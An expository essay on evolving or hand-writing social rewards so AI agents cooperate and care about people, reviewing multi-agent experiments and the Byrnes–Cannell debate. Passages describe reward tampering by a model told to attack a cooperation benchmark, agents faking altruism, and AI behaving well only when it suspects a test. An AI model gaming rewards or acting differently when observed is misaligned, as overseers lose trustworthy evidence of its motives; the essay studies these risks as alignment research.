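Altruism spread in the model even when agents met at random and groups were not scored. Salahshour and Couzin say it is crucial that agents can recognise one another's altruism, which their model assumes they do perfectly. They think this assumption could be realistic in small groups or where agents have reputations. But an agent that could fake a high δ would get the benefits of seeming altruistic without helping others.

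*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes a simulation of predators and prey in which selection works through births and deaths. Each animal inherits rewards for events such as eating and for seeing predators or other prey. Prey commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which the researchers interpret as fear. In some runs, they also evolved a positive reward for seeing other prey, which made them gather in groups. This social motive evolved without a score for cooperation. But an animal can benefit from staying in a group without giving anything up for the others, so this motive is much easier to evolve than a willingness to do work that benefits others, such as cleaning a shared river.

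### Rewards that count relatives

A designer can also write Hamilton's rule into the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, proposed this in 2022. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and h is the share of positions at which two agents' genes match. An agent with genes 1111 and one with genes 1110 have h = 3/4. The inclusive reward of agent i is

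rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) · rⱼ

where the sum is over the other agents. Suppose an agent can pay a cost c to give another agent a benefit b. Helping changes its inclusive reward by h · b − c, so it should help exactly when h · b > c, which is Hamilton's rule with h as the relatedness.

Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 Q-learning agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each. The agents could tell their partners apart but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate with partners whose similarity was above c/b, as the rule predicts, whereas all of them defected with the ordinary reward.

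An agent can cooperate with two others that defect against each other, so the agents don't divide into fixed teams. For example, if helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, agents cooperate when they share more than a third of their genes. An agent with the genes 000000 shares half of them with 000111 and half with 111000, so it cooperates with both. Those two have no genes in common and defect against each other. Rosseau and colleagues hope such relationships will push agents to develop more advanced social strategies.

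In a second experiment, agents couldn't recognise their partners, so they had to treat them all alike. They lived in eight communities of eight, and all members of a community had the same genes. Cooperation was more common when agents mostly met members of their own community and when the benefit of cooperating was large compared with the sacrifice.

Nothing evolved in either experiment, because the genes stayed fixed. People wrote the formula for the inclusive reward, and the agents learned the behavior it rewarded. The results confirm that simple learners can follow Hamilton's rule when their reward contains it. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), a later version of the paper, still leaves evolving populations and worlds with limited resources to future work.

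An AI agent that cares about others in proportion to shared genes would care most about copies of itself. It would not care about people unless a designer assigned them some of its artificial genes.

### Searching with language models

Language models have made it easier to generate rewards for groups of agents, but this doesn't automatically address social dilemmas. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) uses a search much like Eureka's to find rewards for teams of agents. The agents completed more deliveries with these rewards, especially where they tended to get in one another's way. However, they all shared the same goal, so the search had to solve a coordination problem rather than a conflict of interest. *Same Method, Different Task* argues that cooperation becomes interesting only when an agent can profit from defecting.

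In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) used Cleanup but had language models write the agents' policies instead of their rewards. The model wrote a program, received feedback on how ten agents running it performed, and revised it three times. The feedback was only the average reward in one condition, while the other added measures of the group's behaviour, such as how equally the agents shared their rewards and how long apples remained available.

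With these extra measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54, where 1 means equal shares. Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs raised the reward less, from 1.14 to 1.37. Gallego explains that a low reward can mean either too few cleaners or too many. The extra measures help distinguish the two, because too few cleaners make apples run out early and too many make rewards unequal. The improved programs adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of waste.

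All ten agents ran the same program, so a program that made one agent leave the cleaning to others made the other nine do the same. As with Wang's shared reward network, this removes most of the advantage of free-riding before the search begins. The design is sensible if one developer controls every agent, but it provides little evidence about what would happen among agents with different owners.

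Measures of cooperation are also open to specification gaming. When Gallego instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system, the model found five ways to tamper with the game. The tampering raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures. The ordinary runs showed no sign of tampering.

### Cooperation with strangers

Wang and colleagues' agents played only with members of their own population, and under the shared scheme all five players had the same reward. Their scores don't measure how they would treat an agent from elsewhere. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced tests for this problem, with 21 games, including Cleanup and versions of Harvest, and about 85 test situations.

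Agents first train together in a game for as long as the researchers like. In the tests, they play the same game with unfamiliar agents and can no longer learn. In some tests, the unfamiliar agents are a minority. In others, a few of the trained agents join a group of unfamiliar agents and have to fit in with its habits. Another test fills the game with copies of a single agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

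The strangers are agents that the researchers trained beforehand with rewards chosen to produce particular behaviour. In Cleanup, for example, one kind cleans only if others are cleaning. An agent that always cleans might do badly with such partners, and so might one that never does.

Leibo and colleagues tested two versions of three learning algorithms: a selfish version that learned from each agent's own reward, and a "prosocial" version that learned from the group's average. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In two games where players have to coordinate their choices, they did about as well as the selfish agents during training, but when they played with strangers, their scores were closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so they had learned to cooperate but not to protect themselves against defectors.

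The result was the opposite in Cleanup, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good agent has to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation. They didn't test evolved reward networks, but the shared scheme of Wang and colleagues also trains agents only with partners that have the same motives, so it seems likely to have the same weakness.

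An agent that fails these tests doesn't necessarily have the wrong motives. Agents learn their policies from both their rewards and the partners they meet, so a benevolent agent that had met more cheats might learn to be benevolent more carefully. Training with a wider range of partners could therefore help without changing the reward, though the search would take more computation.

Later tests use the same approach for language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, in which participants submitted language-model agents for unfamiliar situations. An agent first had to work out what counted as cooperation in each situation.

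A good score with unfamiliar partners is a poor measure of kindness because Melting Pot's main score averages the rewards of the agents under test and leaves out their partners' rewards. Leibo and colleagues measured the partners' rewards separately and found that partners usually did better with prosocial agents, including in tests where the prosocial agents themselves did worse. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a contest based on Melting Pot also ranked entries by the submitted agents' rewards. If exploiting partners raised this score, an outer loop that used it as a fitness function would keep a reward function that taught agents to exploit them.

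## Should human-like social instincts be evolved?

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest only had to get along with one another. A more ambitious proposal is to evolve agents that would care about people. Its supporters would run an outer loop in a simulated society where cooperation benefits the agents, and hope that social instincts develop. These instincts are innate drives and reactions concerning others, such as compassion, guilt or the wish to be liked. Programmers would then use the same instincts in an AI that deals with humans.

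### The argument from human evolution

Nobody has yet written a reward function for compassion, and neuroscientists don't know exactly how the brain produces it. Yet most people feel it, and it arose through mutation and selection, which don't require any understanding of how it works. Human ancestors depended on their group for food and protection, so those born with some concern for the people around them presumably left more descendants than those without it. If simulated agents lived under similar conditions, selection might favour similar drives in them, and the programmers wouldn't have to know beforehand how such drives work.

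The experiments by Wang and colleagues support part of this argument. Their outer loop found rewards that led agents to value one another's apples, but only after the researchers set up selection to favour cooperation.

Selection acts on behaviour, so an evolved agent might only act as if it cared. In an online discussion of such simulations, one supporter answered that altruism takes a lot of computation to fake, so evolution tends to favour some genuine altruism. A pretender presumably has to work out what a caring agent would do in each situation, and also when it can safely stop pretending. Another participant expected agents to evolve ever more complicated ways of detecting cheats instead, and added that even an average person isn't trustworthy enough to serve as the model, since nobody would give the nuclear codes to a random passer-by.

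Much depends on how hard and how risky it is for an agent to fake its motives. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, altruism spread because agents could see one another's motives perfectly. An agent far more capable than those around it might find faking easy, and would have less to fear if the others noticed.

Human kindness may also depend on a balance of power. People evolved among others of roughly equal strength and still live among them, so a selfish person usually has reason to behave well. One commenter took the saying that power corrupts as a hint that human social behaviour is not very stable as people become more powerful, and suggested using simulations to find its limits. The researchers could usefully test this by evolving agents that share food, making one of them ten times as strong as the rest, and seeing whether it keeps sharing.

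### Sandboxes, norms and mothers

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, published a plan in 2022 called *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. LOVE stands for Learning Other's Values or Empowerment, and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a closed virtual world for testing AI. The plan proposes to improve on the brain's mechanisms for empathy, altruism and love by testing successive designs in these worlds.

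Empowerment here means having many options in the future. Suppose an AI can't tell whether a young woman wants to become a doctor or a musician. It can still help her stay healthy, learn and save money, which would be useful in either career. Cannell thinks an AI may not need a detailed model of human values if it increases people's ability to pursue whatever long-term goals they have. He considers empowerment a simpler target than human values, and probably a more stable one.

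Cannell uses "technological evolution" to mean engineers repeatedly improving a design. When a reader asked whether he wanted to discover altruistic agents through evolutionary simulations, he said no. He pointed out that the Wright brothers watched how birds twist their wings to turn and copied it, without simulating the evolution of birds. In his plan, people write the mechanism for empathy and use the sandbox to measure success.

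*Blog post review* (2022), an independent review, describes the plan as potentially important for AI alignment. According to the review, a properly designed sandbox would clearly show whether an AI helps other agents or tries to conquer the world. Cannell replied that an AI might do both, because a well-meaning one might take over to stop others that meant harm. He thinks the real test is what it does after taking over. That makes the sandbox harder to use, since the engineers can't simply reject every AI that seizes power. They have to let the simulated takeover finish and then judge the resulting society.

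*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (2024) comes closer to literal selection. It describes agents that run on language models and live in a simulated society whose norms change over time. Agents that fit the current norms are more likely to survive and multiply, while the others gradually disappear. A generation can be short because nobody has to retrain the underlying language model. But an agent can conform to norms without caring about others, and in a society with cruel norms, this kind of selection would favour cruel agents.

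*Recreating the caring drive* proposes producing something like parental care in artificial agents, studying how it works, and then deliberately building it into an AI so that it cares for humans as a parent cares for a baby. It explicitly distinguishes this plan from raising an AI like a child and expecting it to become friendly.

The author chose parental care because it makes a strong agent look after a weak one. Two adults may cooperate because each expects something in return, but a newborn has little to offer, and humans might have little to offer a superhuman AI. Parental care also seems to persist when surroundings change. Stray animals look after their young in modern cities, and human parents kept caring for their children through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Parents must also predict what will hurt a child and guess what it needs. The author therefore suspects that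 evolution repeatedly arrived at a general concern for the baby, which covers new situations better than a long list of fixed reactions.

The author offers a tentative experiment with these steps.

1. Train an agent to survive in a varied simulated world, and reward it for staying alive.
2. At some point, put a weaker "baby" agent next to it. From then on, the mother's whole reward is the length of time the baby survives.
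3. Let the baby gradually become stronger. In one variant it later has a baby of its own, so that a chain of generations forms.
4. If the mother seems to care for the baby, change the world drastically, and alter parts of the mother's network to find out which ones matter.
5. Work out the mechanism, rebuild it from scratch and change whom it protects.

Survival time is easy to game, as the author acknowledges. If a baby survives for 700 steps on average when it can explore, and for 1,000 when its mother keeps it wedged in a corner, the mother will learn to keep it there. The author hopes that a simple form of caring will appear before training produces solutions like this one.

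The experiment also departs from natural evolution in what it rewards. A human mother gets no innate reward for her child's survival itself. Byrnes suggests that instincts for infant care are mostly simple reactions, such as finding a baby's crying unpleasant and a happy baby pleasant to look at. Evolution preserved these reactions because they helped babies survive, so survival is part of the fitness function. *Recreating the caring drive* would instead put survival directly into the mother's reward and train her network by gradient descent. Any resulting caring would be part of her policy, and there would be no evolved reward function to take out and reuse. To copy evolution more closely, an outer loop could search for the rewards a mother should get from cries and smiles, using the number of surviving babies as the fitness score.

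Byrnes doubted that such simple reactions would work well in a superintelligent AI, and asked why the plan doesn't start from helping a good friend. The author answered that good parents want their children to be successful and happy as adults, even if that means some tears now, and that this intention is the interesting part. Byrnes attributed much of it to culture and people's general capacity to care about others. He added that parents can also have selfish reasons, since a successful adult child may support them or raise their standing. To distinguish care from selfishness in a simulation, he suggested changing who has power over whom and seeing whether the agents betray one another.

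Another critic noted that people can satisfy a wish to look after small creatures by keeping pets. An AI with a caring drive might likewise find something easier to care for than humans. The author replied that a loving mother would hardly trade her child for a cuter toy. But that mother is already attached to her child, whereas an AI would first have to become attached to people.

Another commenter proposed a shortcut: instruct a language model to love and protect all humans as a parent loves a child. The model has already learned from human writing what parental love involves. This takes much less work than simulating generations of mothers, but it gives the model a role to follow without adding a new source of reward. Later training that rewards something else could still teach the model to drop the role.

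### How many instincts there are to find

Byrnes argues that a search like this probably wouldn't produce human-like social instincts, even if the agents became social. People feel affection and guilt, but they also seek status, enjoy a rival's misfortune and want revenge. He thinks these reactions come from innate circuits that suited life in small, close-knit groups of hunter-gatherers. An AI could invent a better solar cell without a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge. Agents that evolved under other conditions might cooperate for reasons no human would recognise.

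Cannell thinks fewer instincts need to be reproduced, because people are born with a few simple drives, above all curiosity and a drive for empowerment, and learn most of the rest. He thinks a desire for status develops as children discover that their parents' beliefs affect what they themselves can do, and so try to influence those beliefs. He explains guilt as regret combined with empathy, and revenge as the result of planning by someone who is angry about an injustice.

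In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes objects that infants can't calculate which actions will give them more options later, and adults often can't either. A reputation for a quick temper may protect someone, but most hot-tempered people have never thought about that advantage. Some take revenge even when it ruins everything else they want. In a reply that Byrnes printed alongside his own text, Cannell says no such calculation is necessary. A baby learns to control its limbs before it knows what they are for, and Cannell thinks the same learning signal teaches it to influence other people's minds.

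Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than they first appear to, though neither offers an experiment that would settle the question. Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, and Cannell called that reasonable. Byrnes is open to the idea that two or three innate circuits account for the most important social behaviour, and that hundreds of others add only details. Both believe that empathy needs some innate circuitry and that a competent AI could lack it. Cannell thinks this circuitry is probably more fragile than curiosity and may be hard to scale correctly, and Byrnes strongly agreed.

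A search gets harder as the number of drives grows. With three drives, each with ten possible strengths, an outer loop would have 1,000 combinations to consider. With 30 drives, it would have 10³⁰. But a short list would help a human author at least as much as a search. If Cannell is right, human-like instincts are easier to obtain than Byrnes fears, and there is also less reason to evolve them.

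### Whom the agents would care about

Byrnes points out that even if the search produced human-like instincts, the agents would have acquired them towards the other AIs in the simulation, not necessarily towards humans.

Byrnes's reasoning rests on how an innate drive could identify another person. A newborn has no concept of a person, so its brainstem has to rely on crude cues. Byrnes cites some evidence that humans have an innate face detector, which responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. He suspects there are innate detectors for speech too, and thinks there must be others for a person's smell and touch. These cues work because they nearly always came from humans in the world where humans evolved.

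Evolved agents would probably have crude cues of their own for recognizing one another. If every agent in the simulation emitted the same radio signal, a reward function that responded to the signal would work as well there as one that responded to minds. People don't emit that signal, so after release the agents might treat humans as members of their group, as outsiders, or as objects to which social instincts don't apply. Byrnes says it is impossible to know in advance which it would be.

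Cannell finds this failure implausible. Agents that grew up with realistic simulated humans would need a strangely specific way to tell real people from simulated ones, and would have to be confident that they had left the last simulation. He notes that people readily see minds in animals and even in lifeless objects, and he regards human sympathy for animals as a side effect of a very general mechanism.

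He also proposes that crude cues could lead to a general concept through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An innate detector responds to face-like patterns. Meanwhile, the learning part of the brain develops a much richer concept of a person, which becomes active at the same moments. The brain uses this correlation to connect the innate circuit to the learned concept. Afterwards, the concept can trigger the social reaction without a face, for example when someone reads a letter from a friend. Byrnes thinks this idea is very much on the right track.

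If an AI worked like this, it could care about people who looked nothing like its fellow agents, provided that its learned concept covered both. But the concept could also be too broad. A sceptical reader told Cannell that a simple animatronic robot gives a strong impression of agency, and that an AI would be wrong to empower such robots. The same reader asked whether the sandbox would include real humans, since including them might make the test dangerous and leaving them out would make the training world very different from the real one. Cannell answered that humans might take part in the early stages but need not stay once the simulation was running.

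Realistic simulated humans would make an AI more likely to recognise real humans as thinking beings, but they wouldn't ensure that it cares about them. A con artist knows that his victims are people. Byrnes's own example is animals, which people sometimes treat as friends and sometimes keep in factory farms. People have the same social instincts and the same ability to recognise an animal in both cases.

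The designers could address this more directly by counting the welfare of simulated people in the fitness function. But they would then be relying on their own measure of human welfare instead of cooperation among agents, with the usual risk of specification gaming.

### Poor candidates, unreadable winners and late results

In February 2026, Byrnes updated his series on brain-like AI with another objection. An outer loop can only select from the candidates its programmers have made possible, and he thinks it could very easily turn out that all of them lead to a callous AI that tries to kill people.

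For example, programmers might set an AI's reward to its pay for useful work plus w times the number of smiling people it can see, and let the search find w. If w is close to zero, the AI has no reason to consider anyone's feelings. If w is large, it has a reason to make people smile by any means that works, including drugs. The search would still return a best value, but trying more values would not help because the fault is in the formula.

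The existence of kind people shows that at least one reward function can lead to compassion, but it doesn't show that the programmers' list of candidate reward functions includes it. They could let the search consider any program, but it would then have to find a good one among vastly more bad ones. Byrnes believes that a safe AGI needs a highly unusual type of reward function, so he expects an ordinary list to contain no good candidates. If he is right, people have to understand a good deal about safe rewards before they can set up a useful search.

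Byrnes also worries that evolution would leave programmers with an AI that is harder to understand and influence. Even in a brain-like AGI with human-written learning code, the world model and value estimates would be large learned structures that are hard to read. If evolution designed the learning code as well, the programmers would have one bigger black box and might not even be able to find the world model or the value estimates inside it. Byrnes wants people to write the Steering Subsystem, the part that computes reward, and to watch what it does while the AI runs. If evolution designed everything, programmers would lose what he considers one of their best ways to influence an AI's motives.

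This criticism fully applies only to evolution from scratch. The reward network that Wang and colleagues evolved had just 14 numbers, and they could roughly describe what it did.

*Recreating the caring drive* gives a different answer, because it proposes studying the evolved agent. It accepts Byrnes's objections to using evolved instincts directly, but gives them much less weight when the aim is to learn how caring works. Mistakes are tolerable at this stage, and some would even be welcome, since a drive that fails in an observable way can show researchers where the failure comes from. The paper compares this work to a study that recovered the algorithm a neural network had learned for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). The right answers were known in that case, but nobody knows what an algorithm for caring should look like, so researchers could more easily mistake a part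 that merely accompanies caring for the part that causes it.

Byrnes agreed that studying the result before building anything from it would be better than using it directly, but he still thinks the results would arrive too late. He expects superhuman AGI to exist, or be very close, by the time developers can run even one lifetime of a sufficiently intelligent agent. Running many generations would take years more, and the experiment might need several attempts, which could turn those years into decades.

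The author replied that the plan is viable only if an interesting caring drive can appear in agents near today's level of ability, which seemed possible. But *Recreating the caring drive* itself says that some animals are too dumb to be caring parents, that AI systems probably also need some minimum intelligence, and that it's hard to see how the plan could work without fairly advanced ones. It also mentions a cat-level AI, and cats do look after their kittens, so something between a grid-world agent and an AGI may be enough. Researchers could study a cat-level drive to learn how one agent becomes attached to another, but they would learn less about whether the attachment lasts in an agent that can reflect on its own motives.

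Byrnes acknowledges that his timing argument may depend on his view that AGI will learn about the world through reinforcement learning over a long lifetime. If AGI instead develops from language models, researchers could run many generations of agents on an already trained model. This search would be fast, but it would mostly select instructions, memories and habits, and would leave the model's training unchanged.

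Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than the word "evolve" suggests. Byrnes wants programmers to write a caring drive, test it in sandboxes as far as they can, and compare it with what neuroscientists know about the human brain. Cannell also wants to copy the brain's mechanisms and test the copy in a sandbox. They differ over how complicated the mechanisms are, how much a sandbox test proves, and how readily an AI's concern would extend to humans. Another commenter on Byrnes's series suggested a mixture, in which researchers run an experiment that is impossible with people by varying the settings of a hand-written reward system across many simulated agents and observing what kinds of character result.

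### Chimpanzees and bonobos

The argument from human evolution would be more convincing if social life regularly produced human-like kindness. Chimpanzees and bonobos, the closest living relatives of humans, both live in groups where individuals depend on one another, but their social behaviour differs considerably.

Chimpanzees cooperate well within their groups but also form coalitions to attack neighbouring groups, whereas bonobo groups often meet peacefully. Biologists link chimpanzees' cooperation to their aggression because strong ties within a group help its members fight together, and success against neighbours can bring benefits such as higher female fertility. An outer loop that rewarded success in a group could therefore favour agents that are loyal to their own side and brutal to outsiders. If humans were among the outsiders, better teamwork would make the agents more dangerous.

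Human infants prefer individuals who help others, whereas bonobos prefer those who are antisocial, as Hamlin explains in *Social Behavior* (2018). So bonobos aren't simply kinder chimpanzees, either. They may prefer antisocial individuals because they are attracted to dominance. Like human infants, they keep track of how others treat third parties, but they seem to value that information differently.

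Humans and other apes all respond to clear signals of need, such as begging, but humans are more sensitive to subtler signs and also offer help unprompted. An AI that helped only when asked would be useful, but it would fall short of the compassion that supporters of evolved instincts have in mind.

Boesch (2012) argues that ecological conditions play a decisive role in whether cooperation and altruism evolve in monkeys and chimpanzees, and that different parts of an animal's way of life select for different abilities. He concludes that no simple model can describe the evolution of social behaviour. Someone designing a simulation would therefore need to specify much more than a world where cooperation is beneficial, because the distribution of food, the size of groups and the presence of rivals could each change the result.

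Animals with the same inherited instincts can also behave differently. Jaeggi, Boose and colleagues (2016) emphasise variation within chimpanzees, bonobos and humans as well as between them, and expect natural selection to favour individuals who adjust their behaviour to their circumstances. A simple contrast between violent chimpanzees and gentle bonobos is therefore misleading. Similarly, agents that behaved kindly throughout a simulation might have inherited a rule closer to "be kind when food is plentiful", and the simulation wouldn't reveal this unless food ran short.

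The two ape species are good evidence that living in cooperative groups isn't enough to produce human-like instincts. They don't prove that evolving such instincts in AI would fail, because two species are a tiny sample and neither evolved under designed conditions. A programmer can choose the conditions, repeat the run a hundred times and keep the best outcome.

Humans are also a less reassuring example than the argument requires. A Washington Times (2019) review of *The Goodness Paradox*, by the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, distinguishes reactive aggression, such as hitting back when shoved, from proactive aggression, which takes planning and often several people. Chimpanzees, wolves and lions show a lot of both. Humans show very little reactive aggression, which is why hundreds of strangers can sit peacefully on an aeroplane, but they have a great capacity for proactive aggression,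 as in torture and war. Wrangham thinks humans became calmer through self-domestication, which began at least 200,000 years ago and was helped by the ability to conspire through language.

A powerful AI that turned against people would be dangerous mainly because it could plan. If selection in a simulation worked as Wrangham thinks it did on humans, the agents could become even-tempered and pleasant but still be able to organise an attack.

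### Foxes bred for tameness

Breeders have also shown that selection can act directly on how animals treat people. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His team tested how young foxes reacted to a person who approached and tried to touch them, and let only the tamest reproduce, roughly one in five females and one in twenty males. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment for decades, reported that 18% of the pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. Foxes in that class sought contact with people, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do.

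Belyaev selected foxes by how they responded to a human, rather than waiting for friendliness towards humans to emerge from friendliness among foxes. Including humans in the selection test is the obvious remedy for the worry that evolved agents would care only about one another. The foxes came from fur farms and had lived near people for generations, so they weren't entirely wild at the start, but they still changed quickly.

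A tame fox does not necessarily care about human welfare, however. It can approach people just because it is not afraid of them and enjoys their company. Belyaev's test never required a fox to give anything up for a person, so it could not have favoured foxes that would. To select for concern, an experimenter would have to make an agent choose between benefiting itself and helping a human, preferably when the agent believed nobody would find out.

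That last condition is hard to meet with a capable AI. A fox pup doesn't know what the test is for, so its behaviour in the test is a fair sign of how it usually reacts. An AI that understood the procedure could behave kindly whenever it suspected a test. The outer loop would then favour agents good at recognising tests as well as agents that cared, and we couldn't tell the two apart by their scores.

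Belyaev also started with an animal that already had fear, play and attachment to its parents. A few dozen generations were enough to change how strongly foxes showed these reactions and in what situations, but the experiment provides little evidence about how long it would take to evolve them from nothing. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an outer loop that adjusts the strengths of social drives in a human-written reward function, a use of search that Byrnes accepts. People would first need to know which drives to include. Byrnes addresses this problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which starts from human social instincts and considers how an AGI could use something like them.

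## Writing social instincts by hand

Byrnes wants to find out how the human brain computes social rewards and then write a similar computation into an AI's reward function. The programmers would leave out instincts they don't want in a powerful machine, such as rage, lust for power and pleasure in other people's misfortune. Byrnes thinks they could weaken some of these, or perhaps remove them entirely, without weakening compassion. But he expects side effects and warns that some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

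### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes calls the result a social-instinct AGI and contrasts it with a controlled AGI. The designers of a controlled AGI decide what it should try to do, such as invent a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and use its reward function and other tools to give it that goal. The designers of a social-instinct AGI don't choose its goals in such detail. They trust it because they know the innate drives its goals grew out of, and because similar drives lead humans to act altruistically, at least sometimes. Suppose the factory for the new solar cells would poison a river. A controlled AGI should avoid this because its goal rules out such damage, while a social-instinct AGI should avoid it because it cares about the people who drink the water.

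Byrnes originally recommended working on both controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI, since nobody knows whether either is feasible or which would turn out better. Humans are some evidence that social instincts can lead to good behaviour, whereas nature has no example of a controlled AGI. Designers could also combine the two approaches, either by giving a controlled AGI some social instincts as a safeguard against unexpected behaviour or by using the tools of control to find faults in a social-instinct AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he is much more pessimistic about controlled AGI than he was and concentrates on social-instinct AGI.

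### Connecting a fixed rule to a learned concept

Suppose a programmer wants to subtract 1 from an AI's reward whenever the AI knows that someone is suffering. The programmer has to write this rule before training, when the AI has no concept of a person or of suffering. After training it may have both concepts, but only as unlabeled patterns among millions of numbers, so the programmer doesn't know which patterns the rule should refer to.

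The boxes world and Cleanup avoided this problem because their programmers gave the reward function direct access to the facts it needed, such as the state of each box or the other agents' rewards.

Brains have no such access. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another part of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, illustrates the difficulty with an acquaintance called Rita, who says something about politics that implies she thinks you're stupid. The remark hurts, so in Byrnes's view it must have set off an innate circuit. But the genome builds that circuit before birth and contains no information about Rita or politics. The cortex learns those concepts later, by finding patterns in sensory input and then patterns among those patterns. The genome can't specify a connection from "Rita thinks I'm stupid" to the circuit, because later learning determines which neurons represent that thought.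 Learning could also make the connection, but only with a training signal that marks the right moments, and the genome would have to provide that signal.

Young geese may show how a brain solves a simpler version of this problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it. Byrnes suggests that an innate visual detector fires at anything roughly mother-like. The detector is crude, since goslings also become attached to boots and boxes. While it fires, a learning circuit picks up what the object looks like in detail, so the detector in effect labels the learned pattern. After the critical period, the circuit stops learning. Its output goes along a connection the genome laid down in advance, so an innate reward for staying near the mother can use it. Byrnes considers this account plausible but says he hasn't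 read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

### Reading another person's feelings

Byrnes published his proposed solution for humans in 2024 as *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It starts from innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people. When one fires, it switches on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".

As in Cannell's account of proxy matching, learning then extends the reaction to people who aren't there. Byrnes assigns this job to small learning circuits, which he calls short-term predictors. Each one learns to predict an innate signal from the concepts that are active in the cortex. A standard learning rule of this kind is

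w ← w + η · (y − w · x) · x

Here x lists how active each concept is, w contains the predictor's weights, and w · x is its prediction. The innate signal is y, and the learning rate η sets how much one error changes the weights. When a big spider appears, an innate detector raises y, and the predictor gives more weight to the concepts active at that moment, such as spiders, webs and the corner of the basement. Later, hearing that a spider is behind you is enough to make the predictor fire, and its output can trigger the innate reaction.

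A brain built like this can generate reward from a thought alone. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains that this is useful because, if only the sight of a spider brought negative reward, the best response would be to close your eyes. The belief that a spider is nearby also brings negative reward, so closing your eyes doesn't help.

Other people's feelings are harder to handle because the brain has no innate detector for them. Byrnes proposes that the brain reuses a predictor trained on its own feelings. While you pay attention to your body, this predictor learns to connect your concept of distress with your actual distress. When the "person" signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body and sets η to zero. Your concepts of feelings then settle on whatever fits the person in front of you. If Zoe looks distressed, your concept of distress activates the predictor. The Steering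 Subsystem then receives a distress signal together with the "person" signal, which indicates that the distress is Zoe's.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and takes no effort, unlike deliberately imagining yourself in Zoe's place. It doesn't have to lead to kindness, since envy depends on the same information.

The pause in learning is essential. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.6 when you see Zoe in distress, while you feel fine yourself and y is 0. If η stayed above zero, the learning rule would treat the 0.6 as an error and reduce it each time you saw her that way, until her distress no longer produced any signal.

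The agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Cleanup similarly used their own experience to estimate other agents' rewards. But the programmers had told them which observations and actions belonged to which agent, and working that out is much of what Byrnes's mechanism has to do.

### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

Knowing how Zoe feels doesn't yet give anyone a reason to care. Byrnes adds a circuit that turns her apparent feelings into reward, which depends on whether you regard her as a friend or an enemy and on how important the encounter feels. He draws it as a diagram, but a simple formula captures the main idea:

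reward = C · A · F · P

C is 1 when the "person" signal is on and 0 otherwise. A is your arousal at that moment, which rises when more seems to be at stake. F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and P runs from −1 if the other person seems miserable to 1 if they seem delighted.

Suppose a friend is suffering, with F = 0.5, P = −0.8 and A = 1. Your reward is −0.4, so you have a reason to help. If the friend is also your boss and A is 2, the reward is −0.8. If an enemy with F = −0.5 suffers just as much and A is 1, the reward is +0.4, and you enjoy the suffering.

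Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

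In this theory, the same circuit also produces the desire for approval. People react strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure is likely to be about you. Over many such moments, you learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular. Imagining their approval also becomes rewarding, and Byrnes thinks this develops into pride and a wish to live up to your own standards.

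The theory predicts that people who are hard to arouse should care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, because they may barely react to a stranger across the room but still react to eye contact. Byrnes hasn't checked this and says it isn't a strong prediction.

The formula also shows how sympathy can go wrong. A friend's suffering produces a negative reward, which you can end by helping or by changing any of the other terms. You can look away or stop seeing the sufferer as a person, which makes C zero. You can decide that they don't matter (A), that they are really an enemy (F), or that they are doing fine (P). Byrnes thinks people do all of these. He is puzzled that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend, and part of his explanation is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

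One reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still want to defeat his side. With a negative F, the formula gives pleasure instead of compassion. Byrnes told another reader that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they pay attention to. That might explain the compassion, if the soldier's wound briefly distracts people from the fact that he is an enemy. But if F can change from one second to the next, it could be made to fit almost any mixture of reactions unless someone finds a way to measure it.

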